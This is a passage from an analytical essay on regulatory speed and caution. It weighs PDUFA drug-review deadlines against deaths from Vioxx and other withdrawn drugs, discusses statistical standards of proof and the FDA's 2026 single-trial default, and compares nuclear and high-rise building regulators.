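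The 2005 paper also expressed the gain as 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. This range comes from dividing the dollar gain by $100,000, a common value for one year of life, not from observing how long patients lived. At $300,000 per year of life, which the paper also considers, the same gain equals 60,000 to 103,000 years.

Using sales in this way could also understate the gain. In the calculation, a delayed drug eventually earns everything it would have earned on time, so without discounting the delay would cause no loss. But a patient who dies waiting for a drug gets no benefit from its sales decades later.

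Philipson and colleagues estimated the harm by adding up the deaths reported to the FDA for the nine drugs that companies had submitted under PDUFA and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They counted 3,252 deaths, which they converted into about 55,600 lost years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they assumed that the FDA would have refused all nine drugs without PDUFA and that none of the drugs had helped anybody. Even this loss was smaller than the gain, but at $300,000 per year of life it came to $13.2 billion, just below the $14 billion at the bottom of the published range for the gain.

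### Vioxx and the deaths nobody reported

The 55,600 years are an upper bound only if the FDA heard about most of the deaths. Its database depends on a doctor, patient or company suspecting that a drug caused the harm and reporting it. The FDA warns against using these reports to work out how often a side effect occurs. One review of the research found that 94% of adverse reactions to some kinds of drug go unreported.

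The problem is especially bad for Vioxx, which Merck launched in 1999 to treat arthritis and withdrew in 2004. Doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when an older patient had a heart attack, and the FDA's database linked Vioxx to only 1,349 deaths.

Epidemiologists can find such deaths by comparing groups of patients. In 2005 David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues published a study of members of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente in California. They compared heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in patients taking Vioxx with those in patients taking similar painkillers. They estimated the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide. If 44% of these were fatal, as national figures suggested, Vioxx killed between 38,720 and 61,600 people.

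A recalculation published in 2024 put those deaths into the PDUFA evaluation and left the rest of the method alone:

| | FDA reports | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths from Vioxx | 1,349 | 38,720 | 61,600 |
| Years of life lost, at about 16.2 per death | 21,815 | 627,264 | 997,920 |
| Cost at $100,000 a year of life, discounted at 9% | $1 billion | $32 billion | $51 billion |
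| Cost at $300,000 a year of life, discounted at 3% | $5 billion | $146 billion | $232 billion |

PDUFA's estimated benefits are $14–31 billion. Subtracting the $32–232 billion in losses from one drug from the highest estimate leaves a net loss of $1–201 billion.

The loss is smallest when the deaths are discounted at 9% and the benefits at 3%. If both are discounted at 3% and a year of life is valued at $100,000, the deaths in the lower estimate cost about $49 billion, and the loss is at least $18 billion.

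The FDA official Sandra Kweder rejected the estimate when it first appeared. "These are not real deaths," she said, calling them the product of a mathematical model and a string of assumptions. A statistical estimate is the only kind available for such a common disease, but its size depends on the assumptions. About 27% of the heart cases in the Kaiser data were fatal, and using that rate would give roughly 24,000 to 38,000 deaths instead of 39,000 to 62,000. A cruder calculation, which assumes the FDA received reports of only 6% of the deaths, gives a similar total of about 22,500.

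At $100,000 per year of life and a 3% discount rate, 11,000 to 25,000 deaths would cancel the entire estimated gain from PDUFA. Vioxx probably killed at least that many people, so accepting Kweder's objection reduces the loss but does not restore a comfortable gain.

### Would a slower FDA have stopped Vioxx?

A more serious weakness is that the recalculation attributes every Vioxx death to PDUFA, while acknowledging that the FDA might have approved the drug without the law.

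Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998, and the FDA granted it six months later. At the average pace of 1987–92, the decision would have come in early 2001. As a priority drug, Vioxx would probably have waited less than average, perhaps until some time in 2000. That year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found at least four times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. A slower review might therefore still have been open when those results came out.

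But the FDA did not order Vioxx off the market when it saw those results. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the agency added a warning to the label in 2002. Since officials left the drug on sale after the trial, they might also have approved it if they had seen the results beforehand, perhaps with a stronger warning.

If the FDA had approved Vioxx a year later without PDUFA, and Merck had still withdrawn it in September 2004, the drug would have been on sale for about a fifth less time. Assuming patients used it evenly over the period, the law would be responsible for about 7,000 to 12,000 of the deaths in the recalculation, at a cost of $9 billion to $15 billion. PDUFA's benefits would then probably exceed its costs, though not by much if the benefits were near $14 billion.

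### Approvals just before the deadline

A link between deadlines and bad decisions would make it more plausible that PDUFA was to blame. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported such a link in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious type, compared with 3% of other drugs.

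The FDA objected at once, and its drug evaluation director, Janet Woodcock, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency also said its records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. That July, Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

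Those percentages amount to about 13 of the near-deadline drugs and 11 of the others. If the near-deadline drugs had run into trouble at the same rate as the others, only about 4 of them would have. The finding therefore depends on about nine drugs, which is why both sides argued over individual records.

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with more data and found that approvals clearly bunched before deadlines. Under PDUFA, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did.

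Their evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are so rare that the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 article, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that its data contained clear errors and its analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli is an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 paper, and the agency had an interest in the answer, but the criticism is plausible. Reviewers may finish easy applications early and need the full time for drugs with difficult safety questions. Drugs approved near the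 deadline would then have more safety problems even if nobody had rushed.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for how new each drug was and whether it had priority status. They also suggested that rushing might do harm through the drug's label, which reviewers tend to settle at the end. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff said they worried about hurrying that step. The main damage might then be a missing warning or an unsafe dose, rather than the approval of a drug the agency should have refused.

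In the last weeks of a review, officials may also have more to fear from missing the deadline than from approving a drug whose side effects could take years to emerge. Carpenter and colleagues still acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### Rushing without a legal deadline

Officials also hurry when the law does not require it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. None of these dates is an official target, so Cohen, Gurun and Li conclude that regulators were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end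 of the year.

In both the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The December drugs were no more novel, and in the American data the difference remained after accounting for how widely patients used them. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for a December decision.

Cohen and colleagues estimate the toll at 1,400 or more deaths a year. The 1,400 figure assumes that regulators approve 77 drugs each December, that a 20% increase in reports means about 240 more per drug, and that 7.6% of the reports involve a death. But a report does not prove that the drug caused the death, and most deaths that drugs do cause go unreported, so the true number could be much higher or lower than 1,400.

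Hurried officials approved drugs, even though refusing them would have cleared their desks just as quickly. This is the opposite of what the simple blame argument predicts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that agencies get public credit for the number of drugs they approve, and that companies and patients protest immediately against a refusal. But the finding doesn't prove that the public would be better off with slower decisions. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty December approval may be closer to the right standard than a careful one in March.

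Studies of review speed in general have produced conflicting results. In 2002 and 2008 the economist Mary Olson found more serious adverse reactions among drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no significant connection in 2008. Both 2008 studies relied on voluntary reports to the FDA. Under-reporting is less of a problem for comparing drugs than for counting deaths, but it can still distort the comparison if doctors recognise one drug's side effects more readily than another's.

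Label changes avoid some of that difficulty. A study discussed on a BMJ blog compared drugs that went through the FDA's faster approval routes with drugs that did not. The faster group's most serious warnings were later changed at a rate between 7% and 106% higher, and fewer than 5% of the changes to black box warnings described a lower risk. However, these routes often allow smaller trials as well as quicker reviews, so the extra changes may be due more to thinner evidence than to hurried officials.

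### How much one drug can weigh

The strongest evidence that the old reviews were needlessly slow is that approval times fell by about a year while the share of drugs withdrawn stayed at 2 to 3%. If reviewers had been using the extra year to catch dangerous drugs, withdrawals should have risen when reviews got shorter. But 284 drugs are too few to reliably show a moderate increase. A withdrawal rate of 2.5% means about seven withdrawals and a rate of 4% means about 11, a difference that could easily be chance.

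Counting withdrawals also gives every drug the same weight, so the count reveals little about how much harm the bad approvals did. Rapacuronium, a muscle relaxant used during surgery, had 11 reported deaths and Vioxx had an estimated tens of thousands, but each counts as one withdrawal. According to *News Briefs*, the FDA approved Vioxx, its competitor Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol at their deadlines. These four account for about 92% of the reported deaths in the evaluation by Philipson and colleagues, though that doesn't show that the deadlines caused the deaths.

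The eight withdrawn drugs besides Vioxx may also have killed more people than were reported. If only 6% of their deaths were reported to the FDA, they killed about 32,000 people, enough to cancel PDUFA's gain a second time. The true figure is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to report a sudden liver failure than a heart attack.

Whether PDUFA was worth it therefore depends heavily on how much it raised the chance of a mistake like Vioxx. The lower estimate of deaths puts the cost of that mistake at $49 billion. Ignoring the other withdrawn drugs, PDUFA was worthwhile only if it raised the chance by less than about 29 percentage points, assuming benefits of $14 billion, or about 64 points, assuming benefits of $31 billion. No study has measured the increase, but it seems unlikely that faster review added as much as 64 points, since the FDA kept Vioxx on the market after seeing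 the warning signs.

A few more years of data would not settle the matter. If a mistake on this scale happens once every twenty years on average, about 70% of seven-year evaluations will not include one. Those evaluations will tend to show that faster reviews barely reduced safety, while most of the others will show a disaster.

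## Does drug approval demand too much proof?

Before the FDA can review a drug, the company has to finish its trials, which take years. How long they take depends partly on how sure the agency wants to be that the drug works.

### The usual standard

In a typical pivotal trial, half the patients get the new drug and half get a placebo or an existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the two groups into a score. A useless drug scores 0 on average but sometimes scores higher by luck. By convention, a drug passes if it scores above 1.96, which a useless drug does 2.5% of the time. The company then recruits enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing, called the trial's "power". Montazerhodjat and Lo call the 2.5% and 80% figures somewhat arbitrary and note that medicine borrowed them from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

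The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on what companies choose to test, so it is not the same as the 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that if companies test twenty useless drugs for every effective one, and 5% of the useless ones pass, at least half of all approved drugs are useless. With the same mix of drugs, if 2.5% of the useless ones and 80% of the effective ones pass, the share is about 38%.

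Requiring a second trial cuts a useless drug's chance of passing by luck from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, according to Prasad and Makary. In the example above, only about 2% of approved drugs would then be useless. But effective drugs must also pass both trials, which they do only 64% of the time if each trial has 80% power, and 81% of the time if each has 90% power.

If luck were the only concern, one big trial would be better than two smaller ones. A trial with as many patients as two 90% trials combined, held to the same 6-in-10,000 standard, would pass an effective drug about 91% of the time. But a separate second trial can expose problems that extra patients don't fix, such as an unusual group of volunteers or a badly run study.

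### Setting the standard disease by disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo asked what standard would do patients the least harm on average, using a method called Bayesian decision analysis. They assumed that a drug is equally likely to be effective or to be useless with side effects, and counted harm both during the trial and after it:

| | Harm during the trial | Harm after a wrong decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
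| **Useless drug** | Side effects for the patients who receive it | Side effects for everyone with the disease |
| **Effective drug** | Everyone with the disease waits longer for it | Everyone with the disease goes without it |

They put numbers on these harms with US data on the burden of disease. The severity of a disease, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease),

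where a year in poor health counts as a fraction of a year that depends on how bad the condition is. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same formula gives 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment, and Montazerhodjat and Lo used that figure for every useless drug. They also assumed that each additional patient per group delays an effective drug enough to lose 0.004% of its benefit, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group loses 4%.

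They then chose the number of patients and the cut-off together. For a trial of a given size, the best cut-off is

*s*/2 − ln(*R*)/*s*.

Here *s* is the average score of an effective drug, which rises with the number of patients, and *R* is the harm from refusing an effective drug divided by the harm from approving a useless one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the second term is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the average scores of useless and effective drugs. For pancreatic cancer, *R* is 0.71/0.07, or about 10. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, so *s* is about 2.8 and the cut-off is about 0.6, far below the usual 1.96.

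Suppose companies ran trials of that size on 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of them effective. With the usual cut-off, the FDA would approve about 1 useless drug and refuse about 10 effective ones. With the lower cut-off, it would approve about 14 useless drugs and refuse fewer than 1 effective one. Because each wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as each wrongful approval, the lower cut-off would reduce the total harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths.

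For less severe diseases, the best standard is much stricter:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These figures come from the 2015 working paper. The main result held up in the version that Montazerhodjat and Lo published with Leah Isakov in 2019, where the best rate is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

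### Too strict or too lax?

Tabarrok's essay for the Foundation for Economic Education praised the 2015 paper and took it as support for the view that the FDA is far too conservative, but the paper's results are more mixed. The best rate is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases it covers, so by this measure the usual standard is too strict for them. The standard is too lax for the other five, where the best rate is below 2.5%: chronic lung disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Those five account for about three-quarters of all cases on the list.

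The paper also gives little support to the complaint that the FDA demands overly large trials. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than a conventional one with 90% power. Refusing an effective drug for a serious or common disease does enough harm to justify recruiting more patients to avoid that mistake.

The comparisons above set the best rates against the standard for a single trial. When the FDA required two trials, a useless drug had only a 0.06% chance of approval, far below the best rate for any of the 25 diseases, including prostate cancer. So the critics have a much stronger case against the two-trial rule than against the 2.5% cut-off. But the FDA had been relaxing that rule for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting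 studies was one. According to Prasad and Makary, single trials had supported most cancer drug approvals. So the agency was already asking for less proof in a field with many deadly diseases, which is roughly what the model implies it should do.

Habit is a more likely explanation for the uniform 2.5% threshold than fear of blame. Officials who feared a scandal would presumably be strictest about drugs for millions of mildly ill people, but 2.5% is too lax for those drugs.

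### How much depends on the assumptions

The 27.9% figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo report it for a 60% chance that the drug works. The last three rows below come from putting other values into their formulas.

| Assumption for pancreatic cancer | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
| --- | --- |
| Original assumptions | 27.9% |
| 60% of drugs are effective, not 50% | 51.2% |
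| 30% of drugs are effective | About 11% |
| Effective drugs have twice the assumed effect | About 6% |
| Effective drugs remove a tenth of the disease's burden | About 3.5% |

Assuming that a new drug has a 50% chance of working is generous, since only 25 to 30% of drugs that enter Phase 3 advance beyond it. Some effective drugs fail by chance or because they are too toxic, but the share that work is probably closer to 30% than to 50%.

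Lowering the cut-off for approval mainly helps drugs with weak effects, because strong effects are easy to detect. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every effective drug has the same small effect, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients, but real drugs range from nearly useless to highly effective. A drug with twice the assumed effect would almost always pass the usual test in a trial with 1,027 patients per group, so a lower cut-off would save hardly any such drugs.

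The last row of the table shows the most serious problem. The model treats the harm from refusing an effective drug as the full burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured patients, yet it also assumes that the drug's effect is small. If the drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the best standard for pancreatic cancer would be close to the usual one.

Researchers later applied the method to late-stage cancers with more realistic inputs, assuming that each drug had a 35% chance of working and that effective drugs lengthen survival by about 30%. The best rate for pancreatic cancer was again about 27%, partly because recruiting patients with a rare and quickly fatal disease is slow, so many would die during a larger trial. For brain cancer the best rate was 48%, but it dropped to 19% when the researchers lowered the chance that a drug works to 20%. All 23 late-stage cancers had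 best rates well above 2.5%, whereas the best rate for trials in early-stage prostate cancer was below 2%. The case for accepting weaker proof in the deadliest cancers is therefore fairly robust, but the exact percentages from these models are not reliable.

### What companies would submit

Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that companies would test the same drugs whatever the standard. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the standard affects which drugs companies test. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does. It can run up to two trials, whose results are public, and at each stage it can apply for approval, test again or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the company, because a mediocre drug may be profitable without being good enough for the public.

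If the regulator approved every drug that succeeded in its first trial, companies with weaker drugs would also apply after a single success. The regulator therefore refuses some of these applications, including some for good drugs, so that companies with weaker drugs gain little by applying early. These refusals discourage the worst applications, but the regulator still can't separate drugs that are just good enough from those that fall just short. Raising the standard leads to fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals.

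When applying is expensive, the regulator takes an application as a sign that the company believes in its drug, and so approves a larger share of applications. This makes wrongful refusals rarer but wrongful approvals more common.

Much of this sorting happens before companies apply for approval. Of 16,723 drugs that companies had tested on people, they had submitted only 2,789 to the FDA. Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions on drugs the agency approved, treating later label warnings and withdrawals in other countries as signs of a wrongful approval. Among drugs that experienced companies had spent a long time developing, greater experience went with fewer withdrawals, as they predicted. They predicted the reverse for drugs with short development, but that pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs. The tests also compare companies of different sizes rather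 than different standards of proof, so they cannot show how many more weak drugs companies would submit if the FDA relaxed its standard.

A simple calculation suggests that companies could test a large number of useless drugs. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calculates when a company would profit from testing a drug it knows to be useless, assuming that a Phase 3 trial costs $50 million. With a 2.5% chance of approval, the company profits on average if approval is worth more than $2 billion. With a 27.9% chance, approval needs to be worth only about $180 million. The paper also considers a rule that approves a drug if either of two trials succeeds, which gives a useless drug a 4.9% chance. It notes that the FDA approved aducanumab after one trial succeeded and the other failed.

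Companies rarely know that a drug is useless, but they often have doubtful ones, and a lower standard of proof makes more of those worth testing. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) argues that even requiring two successful trials may not deter companies from testing unpromising drugs if approval is worth $100 billion or more. The paper acknowledges that its model gives companies the full reward even for ineffective drugs. In practice, those drugs might sell poorly if, as Peltzman expected, doctors stop prescribing them after trying them.

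If a lower standard led companies to submit so many weak drugs that the share of effective ones fell from 50% to 30%, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 11%. An agency that had adopted the 28% standard would then be too lenient. A strict standard, on the other hand, may lead a company to abandon a good drug with a small market because proving that it works would cost too much.

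### What proof is worth after approval

Doctors and insurers also rely on the FDA's standard when choosing drugs. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) examine whether approval rules affect consumers' initial confidence in a product as well as its safety and quality.

A looser standard of proof could considerably reduce confidence in approved drugs. If half of all tested drugs are effective, about 3% of those that pass a conventional trial are useless. Under the 27.9% standard for pancreatic cancer, 22% would be. A doctor could no longer assume that an approved drug works, and an insurer would have good reason to ask for another trial.

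Doubts about approved drugs would cancel some of the gain from a lower standard. In a trial with 1,027 patients per group, lowering the cut-off raises an effective drug's chance of approval from 81% to 99%. But if doubts meant that each approved effective drug reached only 82% as many patients, patients as a whole would benefit no more than before, and they would take more useless drugs. The FDA could avoid some of this by publishing how strong the evidence for each drug was, so that doctors didn't have to treat every approval alike.

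### Two changes in 2026

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand (the prior). According to *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, the main change is that a company with substantial prior information no longer has to limit the chance that a useless drug would pass. It can instead agree with the FDA on another test of success, including one based on risks and benefits. The limit still applies if the prior contains no real information.

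Whether a trial succeeds can depend on the prior, the estimated chance before the trial that the drug works. In a trial with 90% power, an effective drug is about three times as likely as a useless one to score exactly 1.96. After that score, a prior of 50% rises to 75%, a prior of 80% to 92%, and a prior of 10% to 25%. If success required at least a 90% chance that the drug works, the trial would succeed only with the 80% prior.

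Gelman and colleagues welcome the guidance but warn that companies may choose favourable priors. They propose that companies state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result, and that the test of success be settled in advance. They hope explicit priors will make decisions more consistent, and cite a survey of 912 FDA applications in which some approvals after a further review came from reinterpreting old evidence rather than from new data.

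The second change was the one-trial default, which Prasad and Makary announced in February. Since 1997, the law had allowed the FDA to rely on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as animal studies, results for a related disease or an understanding of how the drug works. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial and supporting evidence. Prasad and Makary had already responded to the objection that little would change, arguing that a default influences what companies and officials regard as normal.

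Prasad and Makary argue that two trials made sense when companies had little idea how the substances they tested acted in the body. Today researchers can often follow a drug's effect from its target to the patient's symptoms. They cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death statistics. They add that a second trial doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first, such as a comparison with an outdated treatment.

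But imatinib is exceptional. An effective drug is 32 times as likely as a useless one to pass a second trial with 80% power and a 2.5% cut-off. The confirmatory evidence would have to be equally strong to replace that trial fully. Knowledge of how a drug works is rarely that strong, because most drugs that enter Phase 3 have a plausible mechanism and promising early results, and most still fail. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026) that he had worked on drugs that did very well in their first study and worse in the second.

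The most senior critic was Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre since 2017 and became head of its main drug centre in November 2025. He retired in December. According to BioSpace, he later said that officials had asked him to approve a press release quoting his support for the one-trial policy when he was still undecided about it. He said the policy and the agency's handling of it were one of his reasons for leaving. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, objected that a two-page article omitted who had been consulted and what data the change was based on. Califf found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail.

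Some of that detail came in June in the FDA's draft guidance, which describes two ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with evidence from early-phase studies. This answers part of Grossman's objection, because weaker supporting evidence calls for a stronger trial. Under the guidance, a drug with greater risks may also need a larger and more certain benefit.

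Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed requiring less proof for deadly diseases and more for common, milder ones. Prasad and Makary's new default requires less proof for all diseases, and the exceptions they listed depend on how the drug works, what the trial measured and whether the trial had flaws, not on how severe the disease is. A diabetes drug with a well-understood mechanism could therefore need only one trial, although by the model's estimate even the 2.5% standard is slightly too lax for diabetes.

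Companies that also sell in Europe may not save much. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling and go well beyond the usual statistical cut-off. In September its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

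There is no good evidence yet on how the American change has affected patients. The public could comment on the draft guidance until September 22, and companies that planned their trials after February will need years to finish them. Kaplan's data end in 2024 and show that approvals had come to rely on fewer studies, but they don't show whether more of the drugs were ineffective. The best early test would be to compare drugs approved since 2017 based on one trial with similar drugs approved based on two, and count how many in each group failed in later studies.

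## Do other safety approval bodies show the same pattern?

Like the FDA, nuclear regulators, building inspectors and research ethics boards work under the rule that nobody may go ahead without permission. These bodies differ in who loses from a delay and whether those people know what they are losing.

| | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Building Safety Regulator, England | Research ethics boards |
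| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What needs approval | Building a reactor, running it and extending its life | Building or altering high-rise flats | Research on people |
| Time taken | 18 months for a recent reactor review | A median of 20 to 32 weeks | An average of 11 weeks in one Australian state |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Applicants, electricity customers, people who breathe fumes from other power stations | Developers, people who need homes, residents of unsafe flats | Researchers and future patients |
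| Who complains | Utilities and reactor start-ups | Developers, housing associations and residents | Mostly researchers |
| What politicians did | Demanded more caution after 1979, more speed since the 1990s | Demanded more speed from 2025 | In the US, pressed for stricter review |

### Reactors

American reactor licensing was slowing down before the NRC existed. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, took an average of 13 months to issue a construction licence in 1966 and 37 months in 1970. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's licensing and inspection caseload had grown sixfold while its staff had grown by half. Each employee had about four times as much work, which is more than enough to explain why licences took nearly three times as long. A court then ruled that every licence needed an environmental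 study, which added about two years to pending cases.

The Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power, so Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but a presidential commission accused the NRC of putting licensing ahead of safety. The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980, began stationing two inspectors at every plant, and imposed eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

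A staff shortage can't explain a rise in fines, so the rise is the clearest sign in the nuclear record of an agency reacting to blame. But it isn't clear evidence of over-caution. Longstreth and colleagues point out that politicians and voters wanted the NRC to concentrate on existing plants and accepted that it might license fewer new ones.

Blame for excessive strictness came later. In 1994, consultants hired by the utilities reported that inspectors often demanded things the rules did not require, and that 41% of the plant employees they surveyed had experienced retaliation for resisting. In 1998, Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. The agency suspended its inspection programme and replaced it in 2000 with one that graded problems by their importance to safety. Yet in 1997, government auditors had criticised the NRC for tolerating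 poor performance at some plants.

The utilities that won this dispute already owned reactors and knew exactly what the inspections cost them. Customers who might have had cheaper or cleaner electricity from a reactor that nobody built weren't able to complain.

### How much of the cost is the regulator's fault?

President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) accuses the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks. As evidence, it compares the 133 completed reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 with those authorised since, only two of which have entered commercial operation. But according to the order, the NRC has authorised more reactors since 1978 than companies have finished, so a refusal to authorise cannot explain why the others were not completed.

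Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as electricity demand grew more slowly and labour and borrowing became more expensive. Their interest returned in the 2000s, and by 2010 they had applied to build 28 reactors. The NRC had grown from 3,100 employees to more than 4,000 to handle the work. Then a recession held down demand, shale gas made electricity cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan revived public fears.

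The regulator did add to the cost of plants that companies built. New rules on emergency cooling in the 1970s forced time-consuming redesigns and closed one plant. The two reactors that recently began operating at Vogtle in Georgia were the first to use a combined licence for construction and operation. The NRC had introduced this licence to stop itself from approving a plant and then demanding changes after it was built. But the design was new, and the builders found that they needed to make 180 changes. Under the combined licence, each change had to go through the NRC's amendment process, which slowed the companies down.

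Longstreth and colleagues list these causes but don't give a percentage for the regulator's share. Licensing times would be a poor guide to that share anyway, because the cost of a delay depends on when it happens. If a company has already spent $5 billion on a half-built plant and pays 8% interest, a year's delay costs it $400 million in interest alone. A year's delay before construction costs far less, because the company has spent little. A regulator that takes a long time to issue a licence but then requires no design changes may therefore do less financial damage than one that issues a licence quickly and requires changes later.

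### The push for faster licences

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC's mission statement, which already covered safety, security and the environment, now also includes "enabling" the use of nuclear technology, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. In effect, Congress told officials with a narrow mandate to consider the benefits they might block. Lyman (2024), in *“ADVANCE Act” Actually a Retreat on Nuclear Power Safety*, objected on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists that Congress was about to erase 50 years of independent safety oversight.

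The 2025 order went further, giving the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running. It also capped the hourly fees the agency could collect for a review, and suggested that the NRC had been dragging out reviews to earn more fees. That motive would be quite different from fear of blame, but it is doubtful because Congress sets the agency's budget and the fees mainly repay that money.

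NRC reviews have become faster. It finished its technical review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11% under budget. The NRC (2026) also reported that it had renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), the head of an industry group said companies were getting through the process "much more quickly".

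The rules themselves have taken longer to change. In March 2026, the agency said it was on course to finish its revision by the order's deadline of November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But it did not complete its first major change to reactor rules under the order until October 22. That change lets companies support an application with data from government test reactors, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains. A week later, the agency finalized a rule intended to settle most contested hearings in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

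In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent safety advisory committee to novel designs and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This seems reasonable, since the best-known case of officials ignoring the committee involved a novel design. In 1956 the committee said there was too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, could run safely. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed construction anyway, and part of the fuel later melted, though no radiation escaped.

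It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews are as good as the slow ones. TerraPower has permission to build its reactor but not yet to run it. The effects of the changes are also hard to separate from those of other pressures that came with them. The president dismissed one of the five commissioners, and the order called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing.

### High-rise flats in England

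The Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in June 2017. A public inquiry found that the construction industry could often choose who regulated it, which gave inspectors a commercial reason to be lenient. Builders could also start work before anyone had approved their plans. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator, and since October 2023 nobody may begin work on a high-rise residential building until the regulator has approved the plans. The technical standards for the buildings stayed largely the same.

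The regulator is supposed to decide within 12 weeks for new buildings and eight weeks for work on existing ones. Housing Today (2026) gives the figures for new buildings in August 2025, and the latest numbers come from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026):

| Type of work | Target | Earlier median and approval rate | 12 weeks to November 1, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
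| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 43 weeks, 39% approved (August 2025) | 20 weeks, 95% approved |
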